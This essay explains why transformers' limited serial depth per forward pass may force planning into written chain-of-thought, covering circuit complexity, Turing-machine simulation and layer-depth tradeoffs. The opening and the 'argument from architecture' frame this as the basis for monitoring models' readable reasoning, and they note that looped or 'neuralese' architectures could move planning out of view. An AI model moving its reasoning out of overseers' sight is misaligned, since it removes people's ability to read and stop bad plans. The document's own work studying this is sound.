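# Serial computation limits of transformers as an explanation of planning in generated text

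## How a transformer computes and what a serial step is

A transformer is the type of neural network used in almost all current language models, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It generates text one small piece at a time. Before each piece it does a very large amount of arithmetic, but most of this happens in parallel, and only a limited number of operations can happen one after another. Since 2024, developers have also trained these models to write out long reasoning before they answer. Some of this reasoning is planning, in which the model lists possible actions, works out their consequences and picks one. Some researchers think transformers plan in text because this limit leaves them nowhere else to carry out a long chain of steps. This matters in practice because people can read a written plan and stop a bad one, and they could lose that ability if a new architecture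 let models plan outside the text.

### From text to the next token

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a system for machine translation. Many details of the design have changed since then, but its outline is the same. The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adds information about the token's place in the sequence. In the 2017 model, each vector held 512 numbers, and the vocabulary for English and German had about 37,000 tokens.

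The vectors then go through a stack of layers. The original had six layers in each of its two halves. Present-day chat models keep only the half that generates text, and they stack many more layers. Every layer does two jobs. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the layer computes a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what the position is looking for, the key encodes what it has to offer, and the value is the content it passes on. The new content for position i is a weighted average of the values,

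yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, with αᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the weights αᵢⱼ sum to one. A position whose key matches the query well therefore contributes most. The layer's other job is a small feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. The results of both jobs go on top of the existing vector instead of replacing it, so earlier information can survive all the way up.

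In a model that generates text, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. After the final layer, the model converts the last position's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Each run through all the layers is called a forward pass. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the theory, describes this process as a recursion. If F(w) is the token the model produces for the text w, the next input is w with F(w) appended, and this repeats until the answer is complete.

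Vaswani and colleagues chose this design to get rid of sequential work. The leading language systems of the time were recurrent networks, which update a running summary at each word, so the summary at word 500 can't be computed until the summary at word 499 is finished. Reading n words therefore takes n steps in a row, no matter how much hardware is available. An attention layer instead connects all n positions in a constant number of sequential operations. This made training faster, and the larger of the two models they trained set a new record in English-to-German translation after three and a half days on eight graphics processors. The tradeoff is that a transformer lacks the long internal chain of steps that a recurrent network has by construction.

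### Where information can go

The vector at position i in a given layer depends only on the vectors at positions up to i in the layer below. Information can therefore move to later positions, but each such move also takes it up one layer. Suppose layer 40 computes a result at the tenth token. The eleventh position can use that result in its own layer 41 or higher, but not in its first forty layers, even though they run later in time. Later positions can still attend to everything the model computed at earlier ones, but only from a higher layer than the one that computed it.

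The exception is the token that the model emits, which leaves the top layer and re-enters at the bottom as the next position's input, where every layer can process it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from most of the leading AI laboratories, diagrams these routes and concludes that information can flow from later layers to earlier ones only through emitted tokens. Each token carries little information. One choice among 37,000 tokens carries about 15 bits, while a single internal vector in the original transformer contains 512 numbers. But the model can send information back this way with every token it emits, and the number of tokens is not fixed in advance.

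Between two emitted tokens, the longest chain of dependent computations runs once through the layers, from first to last. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a measure. If tokens count as interpretable and internal vectors do not, the longest uninterpretable path in a standard transformer is proportional to its number of layers. A longer prompt lets the model work on more positions at once but hardly lengthens that path.

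### Serial and parallel work

A serial step is a computation that cannot start until an earlier one has produced its result. Complexity theorists study such steps with circuits, which are networks of simple operations joined by wires. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) explains that depth corresponds to the time a calculation takes when every operation has its own processor. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes seven additions but only three rounds if they are added in pairs, so the total work is seven and the depth is three.

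Extra processors greatly speed up work on some problems but help very little with others. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. Many of the blanks in an easy puzzle can be filled independently, while those in a hard puzzle depend on one another. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total computation as a single hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

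*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives a more exact example, described here with cups instead of balls. Five cups, A to E, stand in places 1 to 5. Someone reads out a list of swaps, and the task is to work out where each cup ends up.

| Swap the cups in places | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
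| 2 and 4 | C D E B A |
| 1 and 2 | D C E B A |

Counting how many swaps in the same list involve place 3 is a parallel task, because each line can be checked independently and the results added together. Finding where cup A ends up is different, because the effect of a swap depends on where the earlier swaps have put things. Merrill and colleagues point out that following people and objects through a story, running a computer program and keeping track of a chessboard from a list of moves all have this same structure.

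The obvious method takes one serial step per swap. A faster method combines the first two swaps into a single rearrangement (whatever was in place 1 goes to 5, 3 goes to 1, 5 goes to 3) and, at the same time, combines the last two (1 goes to 2, 2 goes to 4, 4 goes to 1). It then combines the two results. Cup A goes from 1 to 5 and stays there, cup D goes from 4 to 1, and the final order is again D C E B A. This takes two rounds instead of four steps, and a list of a thousand swaps would take ten rounds.

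Transformers do learn this shortcut. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models on the shuffling task. They then read the state of the cups from the internal vectors at each layer, and overwrote some of those vectors to see whether the answer changed. They found that the models combined neighbouring rearrangements, so that each layer covered about twice as much of the list as the one below, and found no sign that the models simulated the swaps one by one. Some models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible final orders, and then worked out the rest by combining rearrangements.

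Tracking the cups is therefore a partly parallel problem, though the field's vocabulary can mislead. Merrill and colleagues call the task inherently sequential because, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no fixed number of layers can handle lists of every length. Liu and colleagues reserve "inherently serial" for problems that stay out of reach even when depth may grow slowly with the size of the input, so the cup task does not qualify. The stricter usage is safer because a transformer needs only roughly one more layer each time the list of swaps doubles, whereas such slow growth in depth is not enough for an inherently serial problem.

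The number of layers no longer matters much when the model writes out its intermediate steps. It writes the order of the cups after the first swap, reads it back, applies the second swap, writes the new order, and continues down the list. Each line requires computing only one swap, which a few layers can do, so a longer list requires more writing but not more layers.

### How models came to write out their reasoning

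This limit was one reason researchers first had language models write out intermediate steps. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) noted that models that could write a simple program often could not predict its output. They argued that this was partly because a model that must answer in one forward pass has a fixed number of layers, however hard the problem. They trained models to write intermediate tokens, which they called a "scratchpad", before the answer. For 29 + 57, the model learned to write that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then 86. After training on numbers of up to eight digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely on nine and ten digits, while models with one improved steadily with size. On short artificial Python programs, the scratchpad raised the share of correct predictions after training from 20% to 41.5%. But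 with only 374 real programming tasks to learn from, models that traced the program line by line got 5% right, compared with 10% for models that answered directly. Tracing improved once the researchers added more training data.

Within a couple of months, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got a similar effect without extra training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they put eight worked examples in the prompt, whose style the model imitated. They called the text before the answer a chain of thought, and the name stuck. On a set of school mathematics problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. It did little or nothing on problems that needed a single step, which is what one would expect if the benefit comes from the extra steps. Room for extra steps was not enough for models well below about 100 billion parameters,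 which wrote fluent but illogical chains and gained nothing from them.

In both methods, people supplied the pattern for the working. That changed in 2024 with OpenAI's o1. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* credits o1 with making reasoning models popular. About four months later, DeepSeek released its R1 model and details of a training recipe. The new method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, an automatic check grades the results, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Korbak and colleagues stress that this process typically does not grade the chain of thought. Training changes the chain only through its contribution to a final answer that earns reward, much as it changes the model's internal vectors.

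Such models are now standard. OpenAI tells developers that reasoning tokens help its models plan and use tools, and it recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most such work. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude models decide for each request whether to think before answering and how much.

### The argument from architecture

Theories of capable agents had long predicted planning. A system with goals and some model of its surroundings will generally do better if it works out what its actions would lead to, whether the system is a chess program or a person. But the theories seldom specified where an agent would hold a plan while working on it. A chess program keeps its search in computer memory that nobody reads. Language models put a good part of theirs in ordinary sentences ahead of the answer, and nothing in a general account of agency would have led anyone to expect that. The serial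 limit offers an explanation:

1. One forward pass allows few serial steps.
2. Generated tokens remove that limit, because each new pass can build on what earlier passes wrote.
3. Planning often needs more serial steps than one pass allows.
4. A standard transformer has no other route for those steps.
5. The tokens are readable language.

Therefore the architecture, and no deep fact about agency, explains why planning became textual.

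The premises come from different sources. The first two are from complexity theory. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems (2024)* gives the intuition that a model's depth bounds the number of serial computations it can do without intermediate tokens, and that T intermediate tokens raise this number to T. For the third, Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result about planning in Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions whose effects are uncertain. Under widely held conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve that problem in general. The fourth premise rests on the routes described above. The word "standard" in it excludes looped transformers, which run some of their layers several times before emitting a token. OpenAI's Astra reportedly does this, according to Hashim (2026) in *What's neuralese and why is everyone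 so concerned about it?* The fifth comes from Korbak and colleagues, who observe that models learn from human text to use words much as people do, and carry the habit into their chains of thought.

Korbak and colleagues also come closest to asserting the whole argument. They write that for sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers "must use chain of thought as a form of ...", and that humans can understand it by default. They make this claim to support the monitoring of AI systems, and they limit it to tasks that a model cannot do otherwise. On easier tasks, they note, a model may write out its reasoning merely because it tends to. The conclusion about agency goes further than anything they defend, because it holds that the architecture is enough to account for written planning and that no general truth about agents helps explain it.

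## Why a single forward pass cannot do long serial computations

The first premise of the argument from architecture is that one forward pass allows few serial steps. Complexity theorists have made this precise by showing how to turn a transformer into a Boolean circuit of small depth. The rest of the argument depends on what such circuits cannot compute. Some of the central claims about these limits are still conjectures, so the premise is better supported for some problems than for others.

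### Circuits and complexity classes

A Boolean circuit takes bits as inputs and combines them using simple operations called gates, such as AND, OR and NOT. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is again the length of the longest path through it. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families that contain one circuit for each length n. They let the size grow polynomially, for example as n² or n³, and limit the depth more tightly.

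They also usually require the family to be uniform, which means that a single program using very little memory can print the circuit for any n. Without this rule, a family could solve problems that no algorithm can solve, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) explain in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. For example, if we number all computer programs, the nth circuit can output 1 if the nth program eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. Each circuit only outputs a fixed bit, but together the circuits decide which programs halt.

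Six classes of problems matter here. All the circuits in the table have polynomial size.

| Class | What solves the problems in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth with AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may have any number of inputs | Does a list contain the same number twice? |
| TC0 | The same circuits with threshold gates added, which test whether at least k inputs are 1 | Are most of the bits 1? |
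| NC1 | Circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows like log n | Where does each of five cups end up after a list of swaps? |
| L | Programs whose working memory grows like log n | Is there a route between two towns if all roads are two-way? |
| NL | The same programs, if they may also guess | Is there a route if some roads are one-way? |
| P | Programs whose running time grows polynomially | What does a given circuit output on a given input? |

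Each class contains the one before it (AC0 ⊆ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P). Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0. The standard example is parity, which means deciding whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed depth d need at least exp(Ω(n^(1/(d−1)))) gates for parity, which grows faster than any polynomial. Parity is easy with threshold gates because the circuit can count the 1s.

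Much less is known about the complexity classes above TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026 that it was open whether TC0 equals P. It was therefore also open whether any inclusion between TC0 and P is strict, since a single strict inclusion would mean that TC0 and P differ.

### Turning a transformer into a circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that uniform TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision. Logarithmic precision means that, for a prompt of n tokens, the vector at each position has at most c log₂ n bits, for some constant c. A vector of that size can store its own position in the prompt and pointers to a few others, but not a copy of the whole prompt.

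Most of the proof consists of lookup tables. A function of c log₂ n bits has only 2^(c log₂ n) = n^c possible inputs, so a circuit can include one AND gate for each input, which outputs 1 for that input alone. Each output bit then needs one OR gate, connected to the AND gates for the inputs on which that bit should be 1. Including the NOT gates, the circuit has depth three and polynomial size for any such function.

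Each sum in attention involves all n positions of the prompt at once, so the circuit can't use a table and needs threshold gates instead. Merrill and Sabharwal convert each floating-point number into a long integer, add the integers exactly, and round the result back to floating point. The exponents have only logarithmically many bits, so the integers have polynomially many digits, and threshold circuits of constant depth can add n integers of that length. These circuits use a row of threshold gates, one for each possible count k, to determine in a single step how many of the digits in a column are 1.

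If s is the depth of the adding circuit, one transformer layer becomes the following:

| Step in the layer | Method | Circuit depth |
|---|---|---|
| Score every pair of positions (query against key) | Lookup tables, all pairs in parallel | 3 |
| Add up the scores, so that the weights can sum to one | Threshold addition | s |
| Multiply each value by its weight | Lookup tables, in parallel | 3 |
| Add the weighted values | Threshold addition | s |
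| Apply the feed-forward network and combine with the old vector | Lookup tables, in parallel | 3 |

Each layer has a total depth of 9 + 2s. Turning the tokens into vectors takes another three levels, so a transformer with D layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)D. This depth does not depend on n. A model with 100 layers has a circuit of depth 903 + 200s whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten million, though the longer prompt makes the circuit wider. The second half of the proof shows that a program with logarithmic memory can print the whole circuit, so the family is uniform.

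No amount of training takes a model past the bound, because the argument holds for any weights: a lookup table can replace any scoring function or feed-forward network. But the bound applies only to a single forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their setup excludes models that read their own earlier output, which is the case where written reasoning becomes useful.

They also stress that the result is asymptotic. It shows that certain problems can't be solved at every input length, but it doesn't rule out solving them for short inputs. The circuit is also far too big to model a transformer realistically. A position in the original transformer has 512 numbers, or 8,192 bits at 16 bits each, and a literal table for those bits would have 2^8192 rows. For practical purposes, the theorem is informative only about how depth grows with prompt length.

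Even so, TC0 includes substantial computations, such as adding long lists of numbers, multiplication and division. Merrill and Sabharwal show that, for any depth D, a transformer with 2D layers can evaluate any threshold circuit of that depth written in its prompt. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that, with enough blank tokens as padding, transformers of logarithmic precision can solve every problem in TC0. A single pass can therefore do a large amount of computation if most of it can run in parallel, with few sequential steps.

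### What the bound assumes

The result depends on the assumed kind of attention and numerical precision. Hahn (2020) began this line of work with a proof about hard attention, where each position attends only to its single best match. Hahn proved, without relying on any conjecture, that such a transformer cannot compute parity or check whether brackets nest correctly. The proof doesn't carry over to real models. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) notes that two layers of ordinary attention are enough for both tasks.

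In 2022 Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith studied a more realistic model, in which a position can spread its attention evenly over all its best matches. They proved that these transformers stay within TC0, but the circuits in their proof were not uniform. *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (Strobl, 2023) extended the result to uniform circuits. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* then removed the restriction on attention but assumed logarithmic precision. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), by the same authors, later tightened that result by proving that one can rewrite any such transformer as a fixed sentence of logic built from "for every position", "for some position" and "for most positions".

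Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the bound to levels of precision that Chiang describes as far beyond what is practical to compute with. Reducing precision has a larger effect. If the number of bits stays constant as prompts grow, transformers are limited to AC0, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta. This is because attention can no longer spread evenly over a long prompt. An even spread gives each of n positions a weight of 1/n, which is too small for a fixed number of bits to represent when n is large enough.

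Logarithmic precision describes deployed models better than AC0 does at realistic lengths, although AC0 is in a sense literally correct because hardware uses a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32. For a prompt of a million tokens, the base-2 logarithm of the length is about 20, which lies between 16 and 32. AC0 would also wrongly imply that a model can't tell whether most words in a prompt are in French.

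### Why five cups are hard

As far as anyone knows, the cup-tracking task lies just beyond what TC0 circuits can do. The pairwise method described earlier places it in NC1, because each round does a fixed amount of work per pair and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the list's length. In the 1980s, the complexity theorist David Barrington proved that every problem in NC1 can be translated into a problem about shuffling five objects, and that the translation is simple enough for AC0. The task is therefore called NC1-complete.

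The translation works by making shuffles behave like logic gates. Let a bit x decide whether a shuffle S happens, and let a bit y decide whether a shuffle T happens. S moves the cup in place 1 to place 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, and 5 to 1. T moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2, and 2 to 1. Now take the list

S, T, undo S, undo T.

If x is 0, S and its reversal drop out, T and its reversal cancel, and the cups end where they began. The cups also end where they began if y is 0. If both bits are 1, the four shuffles together move 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4, and 4 to 1, so every cup has a new place and the list has computed x AND y. A fixed extra shuffle at the end gives NOT, and AND and NOT are enough to build any circuit.

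The shuffles in one such list combine into another shuffle that moves all five cups in a single cycle, so after the places are relabelled, it can serve as an input to the next gate. Each level of the circuit makes the list about four times as long. A circuit in NC1 has about log n levels, so the length of the final list is polynomial in n. The construction fails with four or fewer cups because repeating the trick eventually yields shuffles that do nothing, and TC0 circuits can track that few cups.

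If a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision could track five cups through lists of every length, TC0 would contain the cup task and with it everything in NC1, so the two classes would be equal. Most complexity theorists believe the classes differ, but nobody had proved it when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote. They say it is unknown whether TC0 contains all regular languages, the problems that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve by reading its input once. Tracking the cups is one of these problems, since the machine only has to remember which of 120 possible orders the cups are in.

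With constant precision, the conclusion doesn't depend on a conjecture. A list of swaps can encode a string of bits, with "swap places 1 and 2" for each 1 and "swap places 4 and 5" for each 0. The cup that starts in place 1 ends in place 2 exactly when the number of 1s is odd. A model that tracks the cups can therefore compute parity, which AC0 circuits provably cannot do. But a constant-precision model also fails at parity itself and at taking a majority, so this version of the result has little to do with serial computation in particular.

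### A bound that needs no conjecture

The interesting version of the limit depends on an unproved separation, and the known lower bounds for threshold circuits are weak. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that no explicit bounds of the required strength are known for circuits deeper than a small constant. Chen and colleagues explain that the existing bounds don't help with transformers because they establish only that certain problems need slightly more than n wires, while simulating a single attention layer already takes at least about n² wires.

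Chen, Peng and Wu got around this obstacle by using a feature of chat models that circuits lack, which is that no position can attend to a later one. Their theorem concerns a chain of lookups called L-sequential function composition. The input has three parts: a starting value z₀, functions z₁ to z_L that the prompt writes out as tables, and a query w = (w₁, …, w_{L−1}). The task is to compute

i₁ = z₁(z₀), then i_{ℓ+1} = z_{ℓ+1}(w_ℓ, i_ℓ) for ℓ = 1, …, L − 1,

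and to output i_L. Each table after the first thus needs both the previous result and one part of the query. The prompt gives the tables in reverse order, with the one needed last at the front, then the starting value, and the query at the very end.

Let H be the number of attention heads (copies of the attention mechanism that run side by side in a layer), d the dimension of each head, p the precision in bits and n the length of the prompt. The theorem is as follows. For any L ≤ Õ(log log n), where the tilde hides smaller factors, an L-layer decoder-only transformer cannot solve L-sequential function composition whenever

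Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

Chat models use a design usually called "decoder-only". The theorem holds for all weights and all feed-forward networks, and it requires no assumptions about TC0.

With one layer, the last position must get the starting value and then look it up in the table, but one layer of attention can perform only one of these two dependent steps. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) had already proved a limit of this kind for a single layer and the composition of two functions. For more layers, Chen and colleagues treat each block of the prompt as a player in a game with L rounds. In each round, a player receives messages from the players before it, with at most 2Hdp bits per token of the receiving player's own input. The proof then constructs, round by round, a large set of possible contents for the last-needed table that all lead to identical messages. This set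 eventually includes two tables that differ in exactly the entry the answer depends on. The final position receives the same information in both cases, so its answer must be wrong in one of them.

With L + 1 layers, a transformer whose size grows like a power of log n is enough to do the task, whereas with L layers the size must grow like a power of n. A single layer is enough if the model can write out intermediate results. This is close to the first premise, because for this task each layer allows one more dependent step and extra width is a very poor substitute for extra layers.

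The theorem proves the general form of the limit without relying on conjectures, but no real model is small enough, or has a long enough prompt, for it to apply. For the original transformer, at 16 bits per number, Hdp is 8,192, or 2^13. With one layer, the exponent in the theorem is 1/16, so the theorem applies only to prompts of at least 2^208 tokens, which is more than 10^62. With two layers, the exponent falls to 1/256, and the minimum prompt is far longer.

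Part of the difficulty also comes from the order of the prompt. The model processes the tables before the query, so it cannot identify which entries will matter or combine neighbouring tables ahead of time. An encoder, a transformer whose positions can attend in both directions, can do so, and Chen and colleagues show that it needs only about log L layers for the same task. The cup task has no such late query, and their theorem does not apply to it.

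### The lower bounds of autumn 2026

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, which had resisted mathematicians for decades. The conjecture implies that no polynomial-size algebraic circuit, whose gates add and multiply numbers or variables, computes the permanent, a quantity that resembles the determinant of a matrix but lacks its minus signs. These proofs do not make the cup result unconditional, because they do not carry over to threshold circuits, which only have to give the right answer on bits. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) notes that computing a polynomial formally and computing a Boolean function that agrees with it on bits "are different targets".

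A second result does concern Boolean circuits. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reports that the best explicit lower bounds for circuits of two-input gates with no limit on depth had been about 3.1n gates and, in a recent preprint, 3.5n. An argument in OpenAI's November paper on matrix multiplication gives a lower bound that grows faster than any constant multiple of n. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), this means that an ordinary circuit needs at least on the order of n(log n)^η gates, for some η > 0, to decide whether all the numbers in a list are different.

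This result is a milestone for circuit theory, but it bounds circuit size, while the limit on transformers concerns depth. A circuit can check a list of n items for repeats by comparing all pairs at once, using about n² gates and only a few levels. The problem is therefore in AC0, and a hard problem in AC0 cannot separate TC0 from any larger class. The same is true of the version in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, which explicitly concerns a problem in AC0. These results do not make the cup argument any less conditional.

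P versus NP was still open when Aaronson wrote on 24 November. A proof that P ≠ NP would make some other limits on transformers unconditional. For example, one forward pass solves only problems in P, so the proof would imply that no transformer can decide in a single pass whether an arbitrary logical formula has a solution. The proof would not settle whether TC0 equals NC1.

OpenAI and Anthropic also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis that season. It was a widely used assumption about how long it takes to solve such formulas, so its refutation is a reason for some caution about conjectures in general. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% in response, then raised it to 96% after the proof of Valiant's conjecture. Confidence that TC0 differs from NC1 should be reduced by a similarly small amount.

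### What happens if depth can grow

So far the number of layers has stayed fixed while the input grew without limit. Real inputs are finite, and developers can build deeper models. The cups show how much difference this makes. Take a list of 64 shuffles and combine neighbours in pairs:

| Round | Combinations made at once | Shuffles left | Original shuffles covered by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 | 2 |
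| 2 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 32 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 64 |

This takes 63 combinations in total, the same number as working through the list in order, but the longest chain of dependent steps is 6 instead of 63. Attention is well suited to this because, in each round, the last position of a block can attend to the last position of the block before it, fetch the shuffle stored there, and combine it with its own. A shuffle of five cups has only 120 possible values and fits into seven bits, so the combined shuffle always fits in the vector.

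Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that transformers can carry out such a scheme in general. If the number of layers grows like log n, a transformer can recognise every regular language and decide whether two points in a graph are connected. Earlier work had shown a similar result for regular languages, but with different weights for each input length and without the connections that carry old vectors upward. Merrill and Sabharwal use one block of layers, with the same weights throughout, and repeat it more times for longer inputs. The hard part is routing, because each position must compute where to fetch its partner's result. They solve this by proving that seven layers are enough to compute quotients and remainders of position numbers.

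Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers, as in small open models, are enough for regular languages on inputs of up to 107 tokens. With 80 layers, as in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the limit rises to about 440,000 tokens. The extra 48 layers multiply the length by roughly 4,100, or twelve doublings, so their construction uses four layers per doubling. Trained models can use fewer layers, since those that Li and colleagues examined needed only about one per doubling. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments, the depth that models needed to learn hard regular languages also grew with the logarithm of the length, as the theory predicted.

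Adding layers is by far the most efficient way to solve these problems. Under the usual conjectures, a model with a fixed number of layers would need its width to grow faster than any polynomial, or its number of written reasoning steps to grow faster than log n. The limit on a single forward pass therefore matters little in practice for the cups. An 80-layer model has enough depth for any list of swaps that a person is likely to give it, and if it fails, the cause is more likely to be what it learned than its number of layers.

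The limit matters more for problems at the far end of the chain of classes. Evaluating a given circuit is P-complete, so a fast parallel method for it would yield one for every problem in P, and most theorists believe no such method exists. Deciding whether a fact follows from a list of rules such as "if A and B, then C" is also P-complete. No one knows how to combine the steps of such a problem in pairs, because each level depends on the actual results of the level below. Merrill and Sabharwal's earlier construction uses two layers for each level of a circuit, so 80 layers can evaluate a circuit 40 levels deep, and 160 layers can evaluate one 80 levels deep. For the cups, the same 80 extra layers would allow a list about a million times as long.

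## What generated tokens add to a transformer's power

The second premise of the argument from architecture is that generated tokens remove the limits on a single forward pass. Theorists have proved strong versions of this premise and worked out how many tokens the extra power requires. Their proofs show what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, but training has not yet been shown to find weights that compute all of it.

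### Why an emitted token resets the depth

An emitted token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom, so every layer can process it again. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* describes this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero. If a model has D layers and writes T tokens before its answer, the longest possible sequence of dependent layer computations grows from D to D(T + 1). Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, call this the "effective depth" and note that it grows with the length of the chain of thought even though the model stays the same size.

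For example, in the cup problem from the first section, the prompt lists the four swaps, and the model writes the order of the cups after each swap as a line of five letters.

| Line the model writes | Swap it looks up | Line it reads back | Dependent passes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| C B A D E | 1 and 3 | A B C D E (start) | 1 |
| C B E D A | 3 and 5 | C B A D E | 2 |
| C D E B A | 2 and 4 | C B E D A | 3 |
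| D C E B A | 1 and 2 | C D E B A | 4 |

Suppose the model is about to write the third letter of the second line. One layer of attention finds the second swap in the prompt, between places 3 and 5. The feed-forward network computes that the new letter must come from place 5. A later layer attends to the fifth letter of the line above, which is E, and copies it. The same few layers can produce every letter of every line.

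The model runs 20 forward passes to write the 20 letters, but the longest chain of dependent passes is four, one for each swap. This is because the five letters in a line depend on the line above and not on one another. A list of a thousand swaps would take 5,000 letters and a thousand dependent passes. The length of a written chain is therefore only an upper limit on how many passes had to run one after another.

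In the cup example, a transformer needs fewer serial steps if it combines swaps in pairs within a single pass than if it writes out intermediate results. But writing out intermediate results also works on problems where no one knows how to combine the steps.

### How much a chain of a given length adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, measured the gain by the number of tokens t(n) that a model may write before it answers an input of n tokens. If CoT(t(n)) stands for the problems that some transformer can solve in this way, their main result is

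TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME*(t(n)² + n²).

Here TIME(t) contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. The asterisk means logarithmic factors are ignored.

The right-hand side comes from counting the model's computation. The model makes n + t(n) passes, and each pass attends to at most n + t(n) positions. An ordinary computer can simulate this in roughly (n + t(n))² steps, so a chain can't solve any problem that takes an ordinary computer much longer than that. The left-hand side is harder to prove and needs the construction in the next subsection.

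| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | All regular languages, and everything a Turing machine solves in about n steps |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

A logarithmic chain adds little power because there are few such chains. If each token carries one bit, there are only n^c possible chains of c log₂ n tokens. A circuit can try all of them in parallel, check which one the model would have written, and output the corresponding answer. This makes the circuit wider but not much deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal had placed transformers with logarithmic chains in L, and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* used this argument to tighten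 that bound to TC0.

With a linear chain, the model can recognise any regular language by the method used for the cups. Each token records the state that a finite-memory machine would be in after reading one more symbol of the input. Attention fetches the next symbol, and the feed-forward network looks up the next state. If TC0 differs from NC1, a single pass cannot recognise every regular language.

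The result for polynomial chains was the first exact match between a kind of transformer and a standard complexity class. It covers the problems that seem least suited to a single pass, the P-complete ones, such as working out what follows from a list of rules. But the chains can be very long. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for finding a route through one-way roads takes about n² tokens, or a million for an input of 1,000 tokens. They say that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably intractable in practice.

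Their positive results also assume a slightly idealised transformer, in which attention spreads evenly over its best matches, each position attends to earlier positions but not itself, and the model can rescale selected parts of a vector separately. For chains of unlimited length, Kolaitis and Sengupta list a newer proof that uses the softmax attention of real models.

### How a chain simulates a Turing machine

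A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head positioned at one cell, and a finite set of internal states. At each step it reads the symbol under the head, and a fixed table of rules determines which symbol it writes there, which state it enters and which way the head moves.

A transformer can't overwrite its own text, so it has no direct equivalent of a Turing machine's tape. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the generated tokens instead form a log, with each token recording one step of the machine: the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. Before generating the next token, the model has to use the log to compute where the head is and what symbol is there.

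Suppose the head starts at cell 0 and the logged steps are "write X, move right", "write Y, move right" and "write Z, move left". The moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is at cell 1. It was last there at the second step, when the machine wrote Y, so the cell now contains Y.

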